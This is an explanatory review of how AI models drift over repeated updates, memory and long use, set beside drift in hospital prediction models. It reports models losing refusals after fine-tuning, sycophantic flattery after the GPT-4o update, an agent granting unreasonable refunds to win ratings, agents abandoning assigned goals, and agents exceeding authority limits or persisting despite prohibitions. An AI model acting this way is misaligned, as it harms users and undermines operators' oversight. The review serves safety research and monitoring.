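*HERD* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model in 25 stages and limits how far its behaviour can move from both the latest checkpoint and the original model. In one experiment, researchers removed only the limit relative to the original. The model's distance from the original rose from 0.104 at stage 4 to 0.212 at stage 25, above the permitted 0.05. Its mathematics score fell from 0.885 to 0.395, while with both limits it stayed at 0.823. The comparison comes from a single run, so the exact figures could vary, but the loss is large.

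Later rounds of training can partly reverse the changes made by earlier ones. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) tracked a language model's internal representations over seven rounds of training. In one set of mathematics results, the final distance from the starting point was 26% on the study's scale, whereas seven unrelated changes of the same sizes would have produced about 69%. The reversals also affected inputs from tasks the model had already learned, so a small total change in general behaviour can hide losses elsewhere.

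A limit on drift also applies only to the behaviour measured with its test inputs. In another variant of *HERD*, both measured distances stayed within the permitted 0.05, but scores on general abilities fell by an average of 0.123, about twice as much as with the full method.

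## Experiments on safety behaviour under repeated updates and long use

Fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can happen even when the new training data are harmless. A company that adapts a model to its own documents can therefore unintentionally make it easier to misuse. They tested single rounds of fine-tuning, but a deployed model may go through many.

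### Why harmless training weakens refusals

In a later paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues traced the weakness to the first few tokens of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. According to this explanation, as summarised in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), safety training teaches models to begin with refusal phrases and changes little else. Fine-tuning can then bring back harmful answers just by changing the likely opening words.

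Researchers have proposed rival explanations for why further training can weaken safety behaviour. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes one in which a few unusual training examples overwrite the weights that support refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, favour another, in which models tend to return to what they learned in general training, because it used far more data than safety training did.

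These explanations may partly describe the same process. Bach and colleagues found that the most damaging examples were typically short-answer tasks, where a model that normally writes full sentences had to reply with a word or a label. Such examples presumably change the start of an answer the most, though the experiment did not test this.

### Three harmless updates in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two models on three harmless tasks: completing code, summarising German-language texts and answering science questions. They tried all six task orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and tested every version on the same 240 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests answered harmfully, averaged over the six orders.

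| Model | Original | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates | Range after 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |

In every order, both models ended less safe than they began. More than 60% of the average rise came with the first update, and in one order the last update lowered Mistral's rate from 72.9% to 57.9%. Chance explains little of the difference between orders. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, the final rates had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama.

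Both models complied most often when the science questions came last. When they came first, Llama's compliance rate rose from 5.8% to 10.4%, less than after either of the other tasks. The damage from a task therefore depends on the updates before it, and testing each update separately on the original model would have missed most of the harm here.

The updates also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests. The original Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After three updates, it refused only 11.1%, averaged over three of the orders. Part of the change was therefore a general drop in refusals, which would help users with legitimate questions as well as those with harmful ones.

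### What replay preserved

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added the same 500 replay examples to every update. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They trained the model either on the stored answers or to match the probabilities that the original model gave to each token, a method called distillation. The table averages the results over three orders.

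| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

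Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half the harmful requests because the original did. The stored answers gave the model outside information about how to behave, so they could make it safer than the original. But they also made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests.

Using both methods kept harmful compliance below its starting level in all six orders, with averages of 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so an engineer checking only those would have missed the unnecessary refusals. A replay set split evenly between harmful and harmless requests reduced these refusals by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested on Mistral, while harmful compliance rose by one to six points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not vary the number of replay examples, so the experiment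 does not show how few would be enough.

They also tested whether an internal measurement could replace these behavioural tests. In many open models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's internal representations. The similarity between a model's original and final directions is 1 if the direction has not changed. For Mistral, the similarity was 0.74 without replay, and the model answered 69.6% of harmful requests. After training on stored answers, the similarity was 0.72, but the model answered only 1.0%. A monitor that tracked only the size of the internal change could not have identified the safer model.

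### Protecting directions or skipping examples

Guo and colleagues try to prevent the loss by restricting how the weights can change. Their method, SafeAnchor, uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which a change to the weights would most affect safe answers. Like EWC, it relies on Fisher information, but it considers combinations of weights instead of each weight separately. In each layer, about eight directions account for 90% of the measured effect. If the columns of V are these directions and g is the gradient from the new task, training uses

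g − V·Vᵀ·g

which removes the part of the update that lies along the protected directions. If the only protected direction is the first axis, for example, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). SafeAnchor loosens the restriction in layers that matter less for safety and penalises changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. It also tests refusals after each update and replays safety examples if the rate has fallen more than 5% below that of the original model.

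Bach and colleagues restrict the training data instead. Their method calculates how large a gradient each example would produce, then trains on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size. This leaves out the examples that would change the model most, and it requires no safety data.

The table compares SafeAnchor and sample selection with ordinary fine-tuning. SafeAnchor's safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so higher is better. The safety figure for sample selection is the share of harmful requests answered, so lower is better. This share is averaged over all four stages of training, except for the original models.

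| Method and model | Updates | Original safety | Ordinary fine-tuning | With method | Task score, ordinary / with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAnchor, Llama-2-7B | 3 | 91.4 | 43.6 | 85.2 | 62.7 / 61.4 |
| SafeAnchor, Mistral-7B | 3 | 88.7 | 39.2 | 82.6 | 65.3 / 63.8 |
| Selection, Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2.1% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 59.1 / 60.9 |
| Selection, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3.2% | 44.2% | 18.3% | 46.5 / 46.4 |

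SafeAnchor kept 93% of the original safety score and lost 1.3 to 1.5 points of task performance. It slowed the decline in safety but did not stop it. In a longer test on Llama-2, the score fell to 81.6 after five updates, or about two points per update. At that rate, the score would fall by nearly 40 points after 20 updates, though nobody has tested a sequence that long. Guo and colleagues note that over many updates the protected directions could leave too little room for new learning.

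Sample selection reduced task performance little or not at all, but harmful compliance remained well above its original level. Training on a random fifth of the examples reduced compliance only to 31.1% on Qwen2.5 and 31.9% on Llama, so most of the method's benefit comes from which examples it leaves out. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced compliance more than the method did, to 8.4% and 13.3%, but task scores were one or two points lower. Sample selection adds 51% to the computation.

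These results don't show which remedy is best. Guo and colleagues' starting score for Mistral is possible only if it refused at least 66% of harmful requests, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral refused or failed to answer only 48%. Different model versions, requests or judging methods could explain the gap. The two studies also had different results with simple replay. Guo and colleagues found that mixing in 10% safety data left Llama-2's score at 64.8, but a similar share of stored answers almost eliminated harmful compliance in the other study. The safety examples differed, and Guo and colleagues' score also covers truthfulness and bias, which training on refusals may not protect. SafeAnchor's advantage over replay may therefore depend on which examples the operator stores.

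### Agents that change themselves

Self-evolving agents learn from their own attempts, rather than from data chosen by engineers as in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call unintended harmful changes in these agents "misevolution". They looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows).

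Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model gave fewer safe answers after self-training, even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. In a separate 200-step training run, with tests every ten steps, safety declined gradually throughout. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original level. The decline resembles the one that the self-evolution trilemma predicts. However, there was no comparison model that received as many ordinary updates, so the experiment cannot show that learning from its own outputs was the cause.

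The memory and workflow tests did not change the model's weights. In the memory test, an agent built on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. In the workflow test, software adjusted an agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its coding. The last column shows the effect of a prompt telling the agent to treat memories only as a reference, or to consider safety when choosing between answers.

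| What changed | Response to harmful coding requests | Before | After | After, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory test, refusals fell much more than successful harm rose, because many attempts the agent no longer refused still failed. Measuring only the refusal rate would have made the change look twice as harmful. In the workflow test, the final version generated three answers and chose one, tending to choose detailed answers. Detail is useful for ordinary programming but makes a harmful answer more harmful.

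Memory can also cause sudden change. Shao and colleagues ran a customer service agent through 100 simulated rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. Testing only for gradual decline would have given no warning of this change.

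**Tools.** Agents built on eight models had to write a tool for a harmless task and then use it in a second task with security risks. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The experiment had no earlier measurement and no comparison agent without stored tools, so it shows that agents write or use tools carelessly, but not that they became less careful over time. A test in which agents had to spot malicious code hidden in public software has the same limitation. The best agent rejected only 7.3% of the samples, or 69.0% after an instruction to check for safety.

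Repeated self-revision need not produce steadily growing change. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Their index of drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. But their procedure was designed to stop a task when the index passed a set limit, which could make the average level off, and the experiment had no comparison without monitoring. They also report two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

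### A simulation and an argument about long use

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) reports results from 847 simulated workflows. Drifting groups of agents had a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable groups, and detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. Rath modelled the behaviour of several GPT and Claude models, generated the labels for correct answers and simulated periods equivalent to 3 to 18 months. The paper's discussion refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months, but Rath did not observe any deployed system.

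The simulation therefore shows what follows from its assumptions and does not measure how often real agents drift. Its comparison is also partly circular, because Rath classifies systems as drifting by a stability index whose 12 components include errors and human interventions, then reports that the drifting systems need more human intervention. The index is more useful as a list of things to record in a real deployment, such as which tools an agent uses and how often its outputs change for similar inputs.

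In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) argues that drift in a long conversation can slow down but cannot reverse until the user clears the context. A model infers what the user wants partly from earlier messages, and its reply then joins the context for the next inference. If the user corrects the model, the mistaken reply stays in the context alongside the correction. Yao concludes that the model relies more and more on its own earlier interpretations and less on what the user has just written. In Yao's constructed example, an exhausted user keeps refusing to write a report, and the chatbot treats each refusal as a reason to suggest an easier way of writing it.

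Yao's conclusion that drift can never move backwards does not follow from the premises. An old reply can stay in the context while its influence declines, because the model may give more weight to a recent correction. Yao also accepts that corrections can reduce drift in the earlier stages of a conversation, which is in tension with the conclusion. Several experiments provide evidence on whether drift can move backwards.

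### What researchers have measured in long conversations

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions in which people had used coding agents for real work. For 23 models, they copied one session at up to 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. Because they used copies, the questions could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual reserved manner of an AI assistant.

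After the real session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the meaningless text. The drop was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the drop seems to come from working on real code rather than from the build-up of one particular session's history. Coding agents regularly summarise the conversation to save space, but this did not reliably reverse the drop.

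Ding and colleagues found that inserting one short exchange, with a reminder of the assistant's role and an example answer, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. This worked even though the old context remained, which counts against Yao's general claim. However, the study measured manner rather than safety. Placebo tests also suggested that other changes of tone had a similar effect, so the reminder's content may have mattered little. A chatbot that misreads an upset user could be harder to correct.

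Drift also varies with the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far the internal representations of three open models moved away from their usual assistant character. They moved most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and were generally stable in coding conversations. Some writing conversations started further away and then moved back towards the assistant, another case of reversal without clearing the context. Ding and colleagues found a different result for coding, perhaps because they used much longer sessions and judged answers to personal questions instead of measuring internal representations.

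Models playing a character can drift within a few exchanges. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an older study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), five models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played patients and completed a symptom questionnaire three times during nine neutral exchanges. Scores were very stable across conversations, but four of the five models reported more severe symptoms as a conversation went on. Testing only the start of each conversation would have missed this change.

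Goals were more stable than manner in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then sent them news and messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps and ten runs, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted towards the environmental goal. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models kept to their instructions apart from minor fluctuations.

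This stability partly depended on a context free of earlier drift. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued its behaviour, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Replacing a model therefore may not remove drift if the new one inherits the old context. The two GPT-5 models' recovery is another example of drift reversing without a reset, although the drift had begun in a different model.

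Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when the instructions explicitly required it to use its whole budget, including existing investments. For most other models, this wording made little difference. An operator should rule out such ambiguity before concluding that an agent has changed its goal. But clear instructions did not always prevent drift. In another test, the models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and had to return to maximising profit after a long phase of reducing emissions. Several put new money into profitable shares but kept the old environmental ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget.

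### Separating drift from noise

A test for drift should use the same questions, settings and judging method at every stage, and compare each version with the original. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and one update raises this to 12%. An engineer needs about 2,000 independent requests in each test for the increase to be twice its standard error. If five such updates raise the rate to 20%, a comparison with the original needs only about 100 requests per test. Testing both versions on the same requests can reduce both numbers, because differences in difficulty between requests no longer add noise.

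Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Stable Personas* (2026), five models played a character in 20 conversations each and rated themselves at turns 6, 12 and 18. For the default character, Gemini's average self-rating rose by 3.2 points between the first and last ratings, about 2.4 times the standard error if the ratings are independent. The changes for the other four models were less than twice their standard errors, so they could be noise. But an observer's ratings of Claude playing the same character rose by 2.4 points, or about 3.4 standard errors. Whether a model seems to drift can therefore depend on the measure used.

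To test whether updating itself weakens safety, researchers have to train on harmless data, since harmful examples could weaken it directly. They also need a copy of the model that receives no updates. If its score changes too, the cause is probably the test, the judge or the software around the model. Testing a particular kind of update requires another control. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, for example, ran a version with the same batches and number of updates as replay but without its training signal. Its harmful compliance differed from ordinary fine-tuning's by at most 3.3 points on average, so the training procedure alone cannot explain replay's much larger effect.

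For memory and long conversations, the control without updates is a fresh session with the same model and instructions. A second control should contain harmless text of the same length, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because a long context can affect answers whatever it contains. Shao and colleagues compared their coding agent with a version that had no memory, so their result combines the effects of the stored lessons and the longer prompt. A third version with unrelated notes of equal length would separate the two effects.

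## What records from deployed systems show

Hospital records are a good place to look for slow drift in deployed models, because hospitals document deaths, admissions and complications for years, whether or not a model predicted them. But the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* found that few studies of clinical models tracked performance beyond 12 months. One study that did so for about three years reported stable calibration.

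Most of the multi-year evidence therefore comes from replays, in which researchers train a model on old records and run it on records from later years. The patients and the changes in care are real, but no doctor acted on the predictions.

### A change of diagnosis codes

An abrupt change in record-keeping can look like gradual model ageing. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) used records of 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The study trained models on each year's records to predict deaths in hospital, then tested them on every year. The inputs included diagnosis and procedure codes from the International Classification of Diseases. During this period, the hospital moved from the ninth edition (ICD-9), with about 13,000 codes, to the tenth (ICD-10), with about 68,000.

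Models generally did well on other years that used the same edition of the codes and worse on years that used the other edition. The share of patients who died stayed stable throughout. Fernández-Narro had merged the codes into broad chapters to reduce the effect of the switch, but the effect remained visible. For example, the circulatory disease chapter became less common and the imaging chapter more common, probably because hospital staff now filed some of the same conditions and procedures under different chapters.

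The link between some chapters and death also changed, which Fernández-Narro calls a genuine concept shift. But the same pattern would appear if a chapter covered different cases after the switch, even if medicine had not changed. An engineer who tested a 2010 model only in 2018 might infer a steady yearly decline and schedule regular retraining, even though retraining once after the switch could have recovered most of the loss.

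The timing of the break is uncertain. To protect patients, the database gives admission dates only to within three years, so the assigned year can be off by one. This may make the break look sharper than it was, but Fernández-Narro reached the same main conclusions after repeating the analysis with three-year groups.

Fernández-Narro also proposes using changes in the data as an early warning, because the years fall into nearly the same two groups whether grouped by data or by model performance. But with only 12 yearly points, any two quantities that each changed once near the middle of the period would match about as well.

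### Ranking and calibration

A model can keep ranking patients well while its predicted probabilities become wrong. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replays several years of predictions about which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. The table shows the AUC, which measures ranking, and the error in the predicted number of beds per day.

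| Model | AUC, 2019 | AUC, 2024 | Bed error, 2019 | Bed error, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.852 | 0.799 | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 | 2.47 | 1.78 |

The retrained model's AUC also fell slightly, probably because the 2024 cases were a little harder to rank. That would explain only about a quarter of the unchanged model's fall. That model's bed error almost quadrupled, mainly because after 2022 it underestimated admissions among the children it rated as high-risk.

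Bed forecasts are sensitive to this kind of error because they add up every patient's probability of admission. If 200 patients arrive each day and everyone's chance of admission rises by five percentage points, the ranking of patients stays the same, but an unchanged model predicts ten beds too few.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports the same contrast in a second emergency model, which was trained on 2016 and 2017 records and run unchanged on the next six years. Its average AUC over those six years was 0.875, higher than the 0.860 on its training data, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is artificially low because fitting a model tends to match its average prediction to the training data. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic, so the six-year average hides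 a fairly sudden disturbance.

Very frequent retraining added little in either study. The second model's AUC was 0.892 with quarterly retraining and 0.893 with half-yearly retraining. For the children's model, the average bed error was 2.73 with monthly retraining and 2.57 with weekly retraining, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some clinical relationships change much more slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* compares ten models, each trained on one year of Hong Kong public hospital records from 2008 to 2017 and all tested on the same 2018 patients. For predicting death, the 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852, the 2017 model 0.878, and the best model, from 2013, 0.881. The 2008 model's AUC was therefore less than 0.03 below that of the model trained on data nine years newer, a gap about half the children's model's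 fall over five years. The published figures measure only how well the models rank patients by risk, so the accuracy of the predicted probabilities may have declined faster.

### Ten years of surgery on veterans

Updating a model can improve one measure of performance and worsen another. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) examined 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other, adjusting its probabilities without refitting it, whenever an ADWIN detector showed that calibration had deteriorated.

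All three models became less accurate and less well calibrated when left unchanged. Over ten years, the detector triggered two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Recalibration stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy, measured as the share of patients placed on the correct side of a fixed risk cutoff.

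For readmission, both measures returned to their original levels or better, but the updated model detected a smaller share of actual readmissions than it had at the start. This probably happened because readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations. Recalibration lowered the risk scores to match, so fewer patients exceeded the fixed 8.8% cutoff. Accuracy improved because there were fewer false alarms, but the model missed more cases.

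The average also hid differences between groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. Its calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women, which made calibration more similar between the two groups. Updating then helped men more and widened the gap again. Davis and colleagues suggest that this happened because men had about ten times as many operations as women and so dominated the data used for each update.

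### When a useful model looks wrong

In a live deployment, good predictions can change treatment and so fail to come true. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 of 1,000 patients as having a 30% risk of death and the rest as having a 2% risk. If doctors don't respond to the predictions, about 48 patients die and the model's AUC is 0.78. If doctors give the high-risk group extra care that halves its risk, about 33 die, so the model has helped to save 15 lives. But its AUC falls to 0.68, and the risk it predicted for that group is twice the death rate on record, so the model appears to have lost accuracy.

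Retraining on these outcomes would lower the predicted risk to 15%, which could end the extra care and start the kind of feedback loop that Perdomo and colleagues describe.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* reports a live trial in which the model's AUC was modestly but significantly lower than in its original test. Clinicians had acted on the model's predictions in some cases, and the trial covered only inpatients, whereas the original test also included outpatients. The lower AUC could therefore reflect treatment prompted by the predictions, the different mix of patients, or real ageing of the model.

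A hospital could separate these causes by hiding the scores for a randomly chosen group of patients and comparing outcomes. That becomes hard to justify once doctors believe the scores save lives. Recording which treatments followed each alert would help, but it cannot show directly what would have happened without the treatment.

### Late, partial and changing labels

Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last three months of 2023 because they needed time to observe 30-day outcomes. A hospital monitoring a live model always faces the same delay with its most recent patients, and the delay is longer for outcomes that take years. Checking a model against outcomes also requires true labels, which may not be readily available, as Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and many health systems lack the staff and software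 to do it routinely.

Some patients never receive a reliable label. If doctors test 90% of the patients a model flags for an infection but only 30% of the others, the flagged group will have three times as many recorded infections per patient even if the true rates are equal, which would make a useless model seem to work.

A model's measured performance also depends on how the label is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tests one model against three accepted definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and reports AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore record a fall in AUC of as much as 0.09 with the same patients and the same model.

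Inputs can also look more complete in old records than they were when the model made its prediction. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, a British hospital trust's models were stable over eight months of past data but did worse on live data. The researchers found that some pre-operative assessment results were missing from the live data and appeared in the records only later. They attribute the difference in performance mainly to these missing results, not to drift.

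### ChatGPT in 2023

Chatbot companies have fewer objective outcomes to record than hospitals, so it is harder for them to tell a changed answer from a lost ability. In 2023, James Zou and two colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Some journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

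Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, suggested that only the default answer had changed, from "yes" to "no". The test contained only primes, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score zero, though neither can recognise a prime. Both would have scored 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes.

The change still mattered to users. For example, the June version added descriptions to the code it wrote, which could break software that expected only code. It also refused dangerous requests more often. GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so the figures are out of date, but the same ambiguity affects any comparison of two versions.

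### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a better-documented case, in which an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their responses. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

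Several checks failed to stop the release. Automated tests gave generally good results, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests focused on malicious users. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

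The user trial was a poor independent check because it partly measured the kind of approval the update had trained the model to get. The testers' doubts came from a different source and were the only warning before release.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept that version intact. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

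This is OpenAI's own account, and it includes no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update and no test that removed one change at a time, so its explanation of the cause is plausible but unconfirmed. The change was also sudden and large enough for staff to recognise within three days, so the case is weak evidence about slow drift.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI did not say how often this happens.

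OpenAI soon announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. In October 2025, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that its latest models were over 95% reliable on long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. This selection makes the test demanding, but the result doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

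Even a low rate could affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users in April, so that rate would mean about 750,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that such estimates are sensitive to small differences in measurement and that later figures may not be comparable. Clinicians who judged the same responses agreed only 71–77% of the time.

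Risk can also build up across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short-lived notes, called safety summaries, that carry relevant warnings from one chat to another. In tests of long single conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI still calls recognising risks that emerge over time a difficult, long-term challenge. Its *Update on mental health related work* also announces tests that simulate extended mental-health conversations.

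Later versions do not improve on every measure. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports that the new voice model scored higher than the older one on self-harm (0.96, up from 0.89) but lower on emotional reliance (0.82, down from 0.88). These tests used difficult prompts, so they too are weak evidence about average use.

### Agents with lasting memory

Stored facts can become wrong as time passes. ChatGPT's memory, introduced in April 2024, began as a list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, reports that these notes tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. For example, a note that the user is in Singapore can lead ChatGPT to suggest restaurants there after the user has left.

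OpenAI's remedy is a background process that rewrites memories using past conversations and the date. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, recall of facts about the user in the company's tests rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, with about one recall in six still failing.

Rewriting corrects some outside drift but can cause system drift, because a mistaken inference can become part of the next summary. Zhu and colleagues found such losses in their artificial histories. OpenAI's yearly scores compare different memory systems and do not show how one user's memory changes over years. Users can correct a summary of their memories, but some errors may go unnoticed because users cannot see everything the system keeps, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out.

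Personal agents can turn such errors into actions. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that can handle email and recurring work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a dot completed a sequence of related tasks in one persistent environment, and the limits of its authority often changed between tasks without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation of those limits, such as carrying information into an unrelated task. With ten tasks in between, the share was 19.7%, and no runs contained a severe violation.

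Longer sequences give the model more chances to make mistakes, but that may not explain the whole increase. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would have raised the share only to about 14%. The rest could be chance, or the model could have found it harder to keep the tasks apart as their number grew. Results for the longer sequence improved when OpenAI explicitly set how much reasoning the model could do.

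Simply giving the model more time had little effect. In a separate test, the model persisted with actions despite a warning that prohibited them. This happened in 17.2% of runs with a simulated limit of four minutes and 15.0% of runs with a limit of one year. But the model spent less simulated time on the tasks in the one-year setting, so the test doesn't show how it would behave over a year of real work. All of these tests predate the release of dots. Records of how such agents behave after months with one user would be much stronger evidence.

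### Missing controls and selective reporting

Netflix keeps an untouched version running beside the updated one for a small share of its members, but operators rarely do this. In medicine, replaying past records can supply the same comparison, but only if the records include the causes of change. *Development and Temporal Validation of Staged Prediction Models* uses more than two decades of records on a lung complication after chest surgery. The hospital had not consistently logged changes in surgery, anaesthesia and imaging, so the researchers could not measure how each affected their model.

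A change in which hospitals contribute data can also look like drift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. The same software's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a spread almost twice as large as the five-year decline in the children's model. If a low-scoring hospital joined a record like this, the average would fall even if performance at every site was stable.

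Published scores for chatbots often lack a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI notes in its system card that the scores listed for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that most scores in earlier cards are not directly comparable because the tests and graders have changed. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably track change over time from the published scores.

Selective publication further distorts the evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 deployed models decline, and that operators publish half of the declines but only a tenth of the stable cases. Ten of the 18 published cases, or 56%, would then show decline, although the true share is 20%. Neither a count of published failures nor the 91% figure from simulated deployments is an estimate of how often deployed systems decline.

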